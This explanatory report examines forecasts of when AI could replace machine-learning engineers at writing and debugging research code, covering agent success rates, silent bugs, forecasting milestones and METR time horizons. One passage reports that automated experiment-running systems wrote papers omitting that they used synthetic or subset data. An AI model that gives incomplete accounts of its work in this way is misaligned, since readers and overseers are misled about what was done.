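# When AI could replace machine-learning engineers at writing and debugging research code: forecasts, evidence and how to bet on the date

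## The work of a machine-learning engineer and the tools that do parts of it

Machine-learning engineers turn research ideas into working experiments. For example, if a researcher suspects that a language model would learn better from a different mix of text or with a different internal layout, the engineer writes code to test the idea, runs it, works out why it fails, fixes it and reports the results. Many AI companies call the job research engineer, and often one person does both the research and the engineering. AI systems now do part of this work, but it is unclear when they will do it well enough that employers won't need engineers for it.

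Researchers disagree about when AI could replace machine-learning engineers at writing and debugging research code, and recent evidence partly supports both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four working hours by themselves in October 2026, up from 23% in March. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor and a command line, to work in steps without a person directing each one. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

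The poll is weak evidence that AI can already replace the engineer, because it asked researchers which helper they would rather have, and a researcher steers the helper in either case. It also covered only 28 people, all at the company that makes the model. Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which would raise the success rate without any gain in ability. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial work to correct.

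People disagree partly because they mean different things by "replace". Some mean that AI types most of the code. Others mean something close to the Automated Coder milestone of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An engineer's daily work shows how far apart these meanings are.

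### One experiment from idea to result

Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models, describes in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) how a team trained SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Training means feeding the model text, cut into pieces called tokens, and adjusting the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and engineers plot it as a curve that they expect to fall.

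The Hugging Face team drew on other people's papers. Aryabumi and colleagues had recommended in 2024 that code make up a quarter of the training text, arguing that code also helps a model with ordinary language. The team tried this in an ablation, a smaller run that tests one choice before the expensive run. Scores dropped markedly on English benchmarks, which are reusable sets of problems with a simple scoring procedure. At 10% code, the English scores were no better than with no code, and the team kept the 10% only because it wanted a model that could program. Even when a paper's advice is sound, it rarely settles every choice. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* that important details are often implicit, scattered or missing, and whoever implements the paper has to fill them in.

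The team next tried five ratios of two large collections of web text, training on 100 billion tokens in this sweep. It also changed the model's attention mechanism and how the code cuts text into tokens. The new model was too big to train on a single graphics processor, so the code split it across two, a technique called tensor parallelism.

The full run used 384 processors and 11 trillion tokens. Its speed dropped sharply within hours of launch. Monitoring linked the drops to slow disk reads, which occurred because the shared storage was removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset during training. The team copied the data to each machine's own drives, but the drops grew sharper. It then reproduced them on a single machine, which ruled out the hardware, and found that they were smaller when the planned run was shorter. That pointed to the data loader, the code that feeds text to the model,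 which was building an index that grew with every training step. The team replaced it with a loader from its previous project.

Now the loss curve looked noisy. An engineer remembered an old shuffling bug, which helped the team find the cause. The replacement loader read passages in order from each document, so one long file of poor code could fill an entire batch. The team reshuffled the data in about an hour and launched again.

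The loss curve was smooth for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, benchmark scores showed the new model doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same point, despite its greater size and better data. The loss was still falling. The team had already tested almost every difference between the two projects except tensor parallelism, so it trained a small model twice, once split this way and once whole. The split model was consistently worse. The code had given both halves the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting values, so they began with correlated parameters. The team fixed this by adding each processor's number in the split to the seed. It found the fault within a day of noticing the gap, reran its comparisons to confirm that the two versions now matched, and restarted the month-long run from zero.

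In the end, the team reported a model competitive with others of its size. Very little of the work that produced it was typing code. The last fix was a few lines long, but to find where those lines belonged, the team needed saved results from an earlier model, a pair of comparison runs and a record of what it had already ruled out.

### Why a faulty experiment can look like a good one

The seed fault is a silent bug, which *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines as one that produces wrong computation or behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. Product code has silent bugs too, but a product usually comes with a description of what it should do. An engineer can test whether a payment page charges the right sum, and customers complain when it doesn't. People run an experiment to learn a number they do not know, so they have no correct answer to check the result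 against. If a new method scores three points below the old one, the idea may be weak or the code may be broken, and an engineer cannot tell which from the score alone.

Faults that inflate the result are worse, because engineers have less reason to look for them. Engineers hold back some examples as test data, to measure how a model does on material it has not seen. If test data leaks into training, the model can fit the examples it will be tested on, which makes its accuracy unrealistically high (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, 2022). *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) lists duplicates, where the same example is in both sets, as one cause. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 200 of them also appear in the training data. A model that can answer 70% of unseen questions, and has memorised the duplicates, gets 560 + 200 = 760 right.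 It scores 76%, the code runs without errors, and people publish gains of six points. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reviews of errors from many scientific fields and found leakage in every field. Its count is a lower bound, because most of the reviewers had read only the papers, not the code.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that Amazon uses before its teams train newly released language models. Across five models and three training frameworks, the system found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training. In one case, the loading code had swapped the rows and columns of matrices in part of a model. The matrices were square, so no size check caught the error. The loss started at 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct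 load, and then fell as a healthy loss does. In another case, 92% of the sampled parameters that a training step should have changed kept their old values, although the loss curve looked normal. These were new models on software that had only just begun to support them, where one would expect the most faults, so 32 in 61 can't be used as an estimate for everyday experiments.

*torchtest2* (2026) examined 28 reproduced bugs from PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Nine were silent, and six of those were in the code around the model, where a checker that inspects only the model would miss them. One program shuffled the inputs and labels independently, so the inputs no longer matched their labels. The sample is tiny, but the SmolLM3 faults were also in the code around the model.

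Automated systems add a fault of their own by leaving important details out of their reports. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested programs that run experiments and write up the results. Some of the finished papers did not disclose that the evaluation had used synthetic data or only a subset of the data, and a reader would have no reason to suspect it.

Silent bugs may not protect the engineer's job for good. People wrote the seed fault and trained through a trillion tokens before they noticed it. In the Amazon system, a coding agent plans the checks, runs them and looks for causes, and 50 of the 61 diagnoses identified the responsible code. When a run on eight machines ran out of memory, a check reproduced the failure on one machine in about three minutes. The agent cannot change the rules for passing and failing. For now, a human reviewer must also spend time approving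 its plans and confirming each problem, though Wen and colleagues say they are moving toward full automation.

### Carrying out an experiment and choosing one

Implementation means carrying out an experiment that somebody has already chosen. It doesn't include deciding to train SmolLM3, or to test one idea and drop another. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter enormously to a project, but their descriptions suggested that these take little dedicated time. All eight called engineering and debugging important and time-consuming. So implementation takes most of the hours, even though a project's results depend heavily on which experiments are chosen. The Hugging Face team similarly says that a flawless test of something irrelevant wastes as much computing power as a sloppy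 test of something important.

All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought that agents would be carrying out experiments from plain-language descriptions by the end of that period, which could cover half their work or more, by their own account of how they spend their time. Two others expected only a modest effect. The sample is small and the interviews date from 2024, but by OpenAI's figures, agents are well on the way to doing what the two optimists predicted after little more than two years.

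AI has taken on less of the work of choosing research ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, and AI with helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of the same group described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited only people with the ideas.

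Implementation and research design overlap. An engineer who asks why a loss curve looks wrong forms a hypothesis and designs a small experiment to test it, as the Hugging Face team did with its two training runs. Such choices count here as implementation because they serve an experiment that is already under way. One of Owen's interviewees doubted that handing over implementation helps research at all, since a person who writes the code sees every decision in it and needs that knowledge when something goes wrong. That is probably most true of entirely new work and less true of another variation on a known method.

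### The job as a list of tasks

Automation arrives task by task, and a job can change a great deal before it disappears. Economists therefore study automation with lists of tasks, mainly O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the United States. Its entries are too coarse for AI research; one task amounts to solving problems involving computers. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category, "Run", covers monitoring runs, operating the hardware and keeping deployed models available. Monitoring means watching training as it happens and catching and fixing problems, which roughly describes the SmolLM3 team's first weeks. Epoch splits a task when AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times.

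Epoch then rates each task by how much of it current AI does.

| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
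| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Up to level 3 the AI is an assistant that a person steers, and from level 4 it takes over the task. At level 3 every piece of work still occupies an engineer. At level 4 one engineer might supervise several agents, so the company might need fewer engineers, though it would still need some.

An average across tasks can hide how well AI does on the important ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve finished models to users. A company that automated the monitoring would still need somebody to launch the runs.

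Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. More fundamentally, it acknowledges that the list describes how people work now, and that AI systems might not need to do all of these tasks. For example, agents that share information in other ways may never need to write a memo of key takeaways. A company could then stop needing engineers even if several tasks on the list had not been automated.

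### Speed-ups and forecast dates

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a worker's output or speed. Suppose an engineer spends 60% of the week on implementation and AI makes that part three times as fast. The same work now takes 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6 of a week, so the uplift on the whole job is about 1.7.

Research acceleration is the factor by which AI progress as a whole speeds up. It is usually smaller than uplift because research also needs computing power. Training SmolLM3 occupied the processors for nearly a month. An agent that wrote all the code in an afternoon would not have shortened the training run, but one that caught the seed fault before launch would have saved about two days.

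Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone usually give probabilities over a range of dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Someone who says 20% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2040 has a median of 2030, but sees an equal chance that the event won't have happened by the end of that year. The remaining 25% probability covers dates after 2040 and the possibility that the event never happens.

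Some forecasts are conditional, most often on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by law, treaty or agreement among companies. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance by the end of 2029 without a slowdown, a 20% chance with one, and a 25% chance of a slowdown, the unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. A bet on the date is settled by what happens, with or without a slowdown, unless its terms include the same condition, so a bettor who prices the early date at 60% pays too much.

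## What counts as replacement: the milestones forecasters use

A probability has to refer to a specific event, and "AI replaces machine-learning engineers" could mean at least three. The first is task parity, where AI matches engineers on a stated set of tasks. The second is employer preference, where a company would rather give up its engineers than its AI. The third is the end of hiring, where companies no longer employ people to do the work.

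Public claims often shift between these milestones. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. Like the answers to OpenAI's internal poll, this is only a mild form of employer preference, because a researcher would direct either helper. The same article reported that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce, which is a step towards the end of hiring. In February Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code, made the much stronger claim that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). Even then, the same people could keep working under a new title.

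How replacement is defined can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task. The median date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Neither question covers hiring, and people may still be employed in occupations that machines could take over.

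### From research intern to superhuman researcher

The easiest published milestone is OpenAI's "automated research intern", a system that works under a person's direction and completes clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The person directing it may well be an engineer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal in October 2025, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes him as calling it plausible by September 2026. OpenAI now says that it met the goal on time by its own measurements. A judge settling a bet might disagree, because the definition has no minimum success rate, no cost limit and no cap on how often a person may step in. Over six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

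*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) calls an AI an Automated Coder if the company using it would rather lose all its software engineers than lose the AI. For its forecasting model, the AI Futures Project turned this into a comparison of output. With no human coders and 5% of the computing power of a leading AI company today, an Automated Coder could keep that company's work going as fast as its human coders could without AI.

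These two versions can give different answers because a company's preference also depends on wages, the cost of dismissing people and whether any engineers still understand the code. Engineers who rely on agents may get worse at working without them, and then the company would prefer the AI even if the AI had not improved. The output version avoids this problem by always using the present-day company for comparison. The AI Futures Project also describes an Automated Coder as "full automation of coding", which is stronger than either version.

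*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the Superhuman Coder milestone for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress. An AI company would reach it if it could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent would also have to finish the coding tasks of AI research, in any researcher's area of expertise, 30 times as fast on average as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which matter most.

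A company with 200 research engineers would have to be able to run 6,000 agents, and a job that takes its best engineer an eight-hour day would take an agent 16 minutes. Together, the agents would do 900 times as much work as 200 copies of that engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% of computing power because they expected AI companies to be spending about that share on automated research by then.

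In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced Superhuman Coder with Automated Coder as its headline milestone, and noted that the new milestone has a weaker efficiency requirement. It said little else about the change, but the reason may lie in the design of its new model, which divides progress into stages. The first stage ends when AI can do all the coding. After that, the pace depends more on how well AI chooses experiments and how much computing power is available to run them. An AI that did all the coding at the speed and cost of the present staff would end the first stage but fall far short of a Superhuman Coder. So the same forecaster should give an earlier date for an Automated Coder than for a Superhuman Coder. Anyone comparing a forecast from early 2025 with one from 2026 should check which milestone each one uses.

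A Superhuman AI Researcher is an Automated Coder that also chooses the experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, which includes setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In its model, the AI's taste must match that of a research staff in which everyone is as good as the company's top researcher. The AI may use 1% of the company's computing power for this. The limit is lower than the 5% for coding because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

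Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe this milestone as the point at which the company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They expect it in 2027 if nobody substantially slows AI development. For an Automated Coder, the comparison is only with the engineers the company already has.

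The research intern is the easiest of the four milestones, followed by the Automated Coder. The Superhuman Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are both harder than the Automated Coder, but reaching one doesn't mean reaching the other. A Superhuman Coder must work extremely fast and in very large numbers but needs no particular research taste, while a Superhuman AI Researcher needs excellent taste but can work at a more ordinary pace. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is harder to rank. A September article in Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, and gives no standard for comparing it with people.

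### A firm that meets the milestone and keeps its engineers

A hypothetical firm produces 100 units of finished experiments a year with engineers and AI together. It would produce 60 with AI alone and 40 with engineers alone, so it would rather lay off the engineers than give up the AI. If the AI also stays within the computing limit, it is an Automated Coder.

Yet the engineers raise output from 60 to 100, an increase of two thirds. If each unit is worth $1 million and the firm pays 100 engineers $200,000 each, the engineers cost $20 million and add $40 million. If the combined output stayed at 100, the firm would gain by dismissing them all only if AI alone produced more than 80 units, twice what engineers produce alone. But if better AI raised the combined output to 180 and the output of AI alone to 120, the engineers would add 60 units and be worth more to the firm than before.

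Real firms also choose how many engineers to employ. Suppose 20 of the 100 engineers direct the agents and check their results, and these 20 account for 30 of the 40 extra units. The other 80 cost $16 million but add 10 units, worth $10 million, so the firm lets them go. It has cut four fifths of its engineering jobs but still needs the remaining 20 engineers.

Large job losses could also come before the milestone. If the AI produced nothing without direction, the firm would sooner give up the AI than the engineers, so the milestone would not have been met. But 20 engineers with agents might still produce 90 of the 100 units. Large job losses can therefore come years before or after an Automated Coder, so a bet on the milestone is a poor substitute for a bet on jobs.

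The employer-preference test gives odd results when AI greatly speeds people up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were true of the invented firm, its engineers would produce about 8 of the 100 units without AI. An AI that produced 9 units without the engineers would then count as an Automated Coder, even though the firm would lose 91% of its output if it dismissed them.

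The 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and a company's output may not rise as much as its employees estimate their productivity has. High uplift also doesn't mean that AI could produce even 9 units alone, because an agent that cannot do one essential step cannot finish the work. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model.

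### What separates passing a test from doing the job

Tests of AI usually come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer, but an engineer's work often has neither. In the "benchmarks and gaps" part of their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic tried to estimate how long AI would take to get from doing well on such tests to doing an engineer's work. They started from the point where AI scores about as well as the best human would in eight hours on RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored machine-learning engineering tasks. They then listed what would still separate that AI from a Superhuman Coder.

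Each step keeps the difficulties of the steps before it and adds another. Lifland, Jurkovic and two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of progress. The table gives their medians from April 2025, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
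| Long tasks | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, at 80% reliability and human cost and speed | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Large codebases | Change over 20,000 lines in files that total over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| No outside feedback | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
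| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialised knowledge | Work on an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | Meet the full Superhuman Coder definition | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

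The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. These sums are only a rough guide to the forecasts. The intervals stretch much further above the medians than below them, so the median for the total is probably higher than the sum. But the forecasters also expected AI to speed up its own development, which would shorten the wait in calendar time.

The estimates for long tasks have some of the best data behind them. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Lifland guessed that an AI that had just mastered RE-Bench would have a horizon of about 2.5 hours at an 80% success rate. A working month of 160 hours is 64 times as long, or six doublings. He estimated that each doubling would take between half a month and 18 months, with a midpoint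 of three months. At three months each, six doublings take 18 months. The simulation behind the forecast varied all these numbers, which is why his interval reaches 12 years.

For large codebases, Lifland again used METR's tasks, in which the amount of code grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. He treated the extra code as two more doublings, or six months, then halved that estimate because nothing else about the work would get harder. The FutureSearch forecasters thought there were too few data points to support such a short estimate, and that an AI might need to understand a million lines to make the right changes. They also questioned whether lines of code are a good measure of debugging, since it is unclear how writing a whole project compares in difficulty with finding a bug that affects 1% of it. The fix for the SmolLM3 seed bug, for example, was only a few lines long.

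The forecasters' estimates differed most, in months, on how long AI would take to learn to work without outside feedback, which is also the gap that matters most for debugging research code. RE-Bench lets an agent check its score at any time, and agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 for human experts. An engineer running a new experiment has no such score, which is why silent bugs go unnoticed.

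Lifland started with how much agents' RE-Bench scores improve when they make several attempts and keep the best. He guessed how much of the feedback problem this gain represented and how much of the problem the earlier steps would already have solved, then used an AI model, o3-mini, to combine his ranges. Jurkovic also looked at how AI did on METR's messier tasks. On messy tasks longer than an hour, AI's best success rate matched what it had reached on tidier tasks seven months earlier. On shorter tasks the lag was 15 months. Jurkovic still settled on three months, partly because an AI that could handle very long projects should already have closed about half the gap. The FutureSearch forecasters doubted that AI would soon plan as well as people do when feedback is hard to get. They also thought it would need to remember the changing and often unstated wishes of dozens of colleagues.

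Later evidence suggests that feedback matters more than the shorter estimates allowed for. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. Its author had expected about four times. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' work, the horizon appears to be a half to a third as long as on METR's.

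Together these make a gap of 40 to 60 times, or between five and six doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate in 2025, the gap would take about two years to close. Lifland's medians for the four gaps from large codebases to specialised knowledge add up to 12 months, Jurkovic's to less than 8 and FutureSearch's to 34. The comparison is loose, since the gap may be wide only because AI has improved so fast on work that is easy to check. But the gap does mean that success on a huge project with good tests is weak evidence of how AI would handle a small experiment without them.

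The short estimates for parallel projects and specialised knowledge rest mostly on judgement. Lifland reasoned that an AI able to manage long projects in large codebases would already have most of the skills to run several at once. His only stated reason for estimating 1.7 months for specialised knowledge was that it "feels a little harder than parallel projects". Jurkovic argued that companies can usually adapt a model to their internal work quickly with further training, and that AI would probably be best at AI research.

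Lifland mentions a METR finding elsewhere in the forecast that gives some reason for doubt. Outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders to resolve issues in METR's own code. Lifland expects familiarity to matter less on long tasks, because they leave time to learn the code. That seems reasonable for knowledge the code contains, but less so for knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why a team abandoned an earlier method.

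For cost and speed, the forecasters could use records of falling prices. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. At that rate, a thirtyfold cut takes about ten and a half months. Lifland thought costs could fall faster, since agents also learn to do the same job with less text. On RE-Bench, the cost of a given result had fallen about tenfold in four months between two versions of one Claude model, though he considered that drop unusually large. Jurkovic used a slower trend of about tenfold a year, but allowed that companies might never let costs rise far above those of a human engineer. An Automated Coder can skip most of this step, because it only has to match the output of the existing engineers within its computing limit.

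The last row allows for difficulties that nobody had thought of. FutureSearch gave the same written reasons for its 14.7 months here as for its feedback estimate, so its total may count some difficulties twice. When the forecast came out, no benchmark could show whether an AI had crossed these gaps, and Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to master all the relevant existing benchmarks before it crossed them.

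## The length of coding tasks AI can finish

Many forecasts of when AI could take over research code start from METR's time horizon, because it measures AI ability by how long tasks take people and has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the best models of the time had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 110 minutes. This task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

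The time horizon describes how hard a task an AI can finish, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times as fast as people do, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may never work for two hours.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions, such as to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program that scores the result (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

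METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Typically, about four people attempt each task. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, successful attempts of two, four and eight hours give a task length of four hours, while an ordinary average would give 4.7. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid time from these attempts, for instance because too few people succeeded.

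Next, an agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on how much text it can process. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, p is the agent's chance of success, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. METR fits α and β to each model's results. A higher α means the agent succeeds more often overall, and a higher β means its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

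At a 50% chance the odds are even, so the left side is zero and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as four hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the two horizons would be two doublings apart. The slope β would then be 1.39/2, or about 0.69, so doubling a task's length would halve the odds of success. The model would have odds of 2 to 1 (67%) on an eight-hour task and 1 to 2 (33%) on a 32-hour task.

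An AI agent with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This limits what a company can gain by running an agent again. If each independent attempt had a 50% chance of success on every task, three attempts would solve an average of 87.5% of the tasks. If only the third with mixed results had that chance, three attempts would solve 62.5% of all the tasks. In either case, somebody would still have to recognise which attempt had worked.

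### How fast the horizon has grown

Most of the rounded estimates below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra works at METR.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
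| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The length of coding tasks AI can finish grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months on average. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months.

METR fits a line through many models instead of drawing one between two, but its doubling time also depends on the starting year. When it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) calculated doubling times of 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The horizon grows less than fourfold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

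METR's January figures misapplied regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. METR (2026) corrected the error in March, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or only about six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

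Growth may have sped up since 2024 because AI companies have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, which puts the recent trend at about tenfold a year, expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. By then reinforcement learning would take up a sizeable share of companies' computing power, so its use could no longer grow much faster than the total. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three measures of AI ability, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reward the model automatically. It warns that other work may not have sped up as much. One would expect the largest gains on tasks like METR's, which are scored automatically.

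The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. The latest measurements are in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and the set of tasks has changed, so they aren't exactly comparable with those in the table.

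Even people close to the measurements have underestimated the trend. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. If the report about GPT-6 Astra is right, a model released in September had already reached about 40 hours.

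### Extending the trend to a month and a year of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, so it would have to double 3.8 times to reach a month of work and 7.4 times to reach a year of work. The dates depend mostly on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
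| 89 days | January 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The reported result for GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check of the two doubling rates. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings. At the recent pace of four months per doubling, the horizon would reach 40 hours in September 2026, the month OpenAI began to release the model. At the long-run pace of seven months, it would have taken until February 2027. The recent pace has therefore predicted better, at least over a few months.

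The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, starting from 5.3 hours it would not reach a work-month until October 2027, while starting from 66 hours it would have reached one in July 2026. The July date is hard to reconcile with a horizon of about a week in September.

All these dates are for a 50% chance of success. The tasks Mythos could finish with an 80% chance were roughly a quarter as long as those it could finish with a 50% chance. If that ratio holds, AI would reach an 80% chance on month-long tasks two doublings later, in about January 2028 if task length doubles every four months, or mid-2029 if it doubles every seven.

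*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's data to the same lengths of work by drawing lines through the 50% and 80% horizons. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different selections of models to get a range of dates. The range shows how much the dates depend on which models are included, but leaves out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. The paper presents the dates as conditional on the trend continuing, not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

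### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't, and it ran short of hard ones. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the later set, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours measured with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are unreliable.

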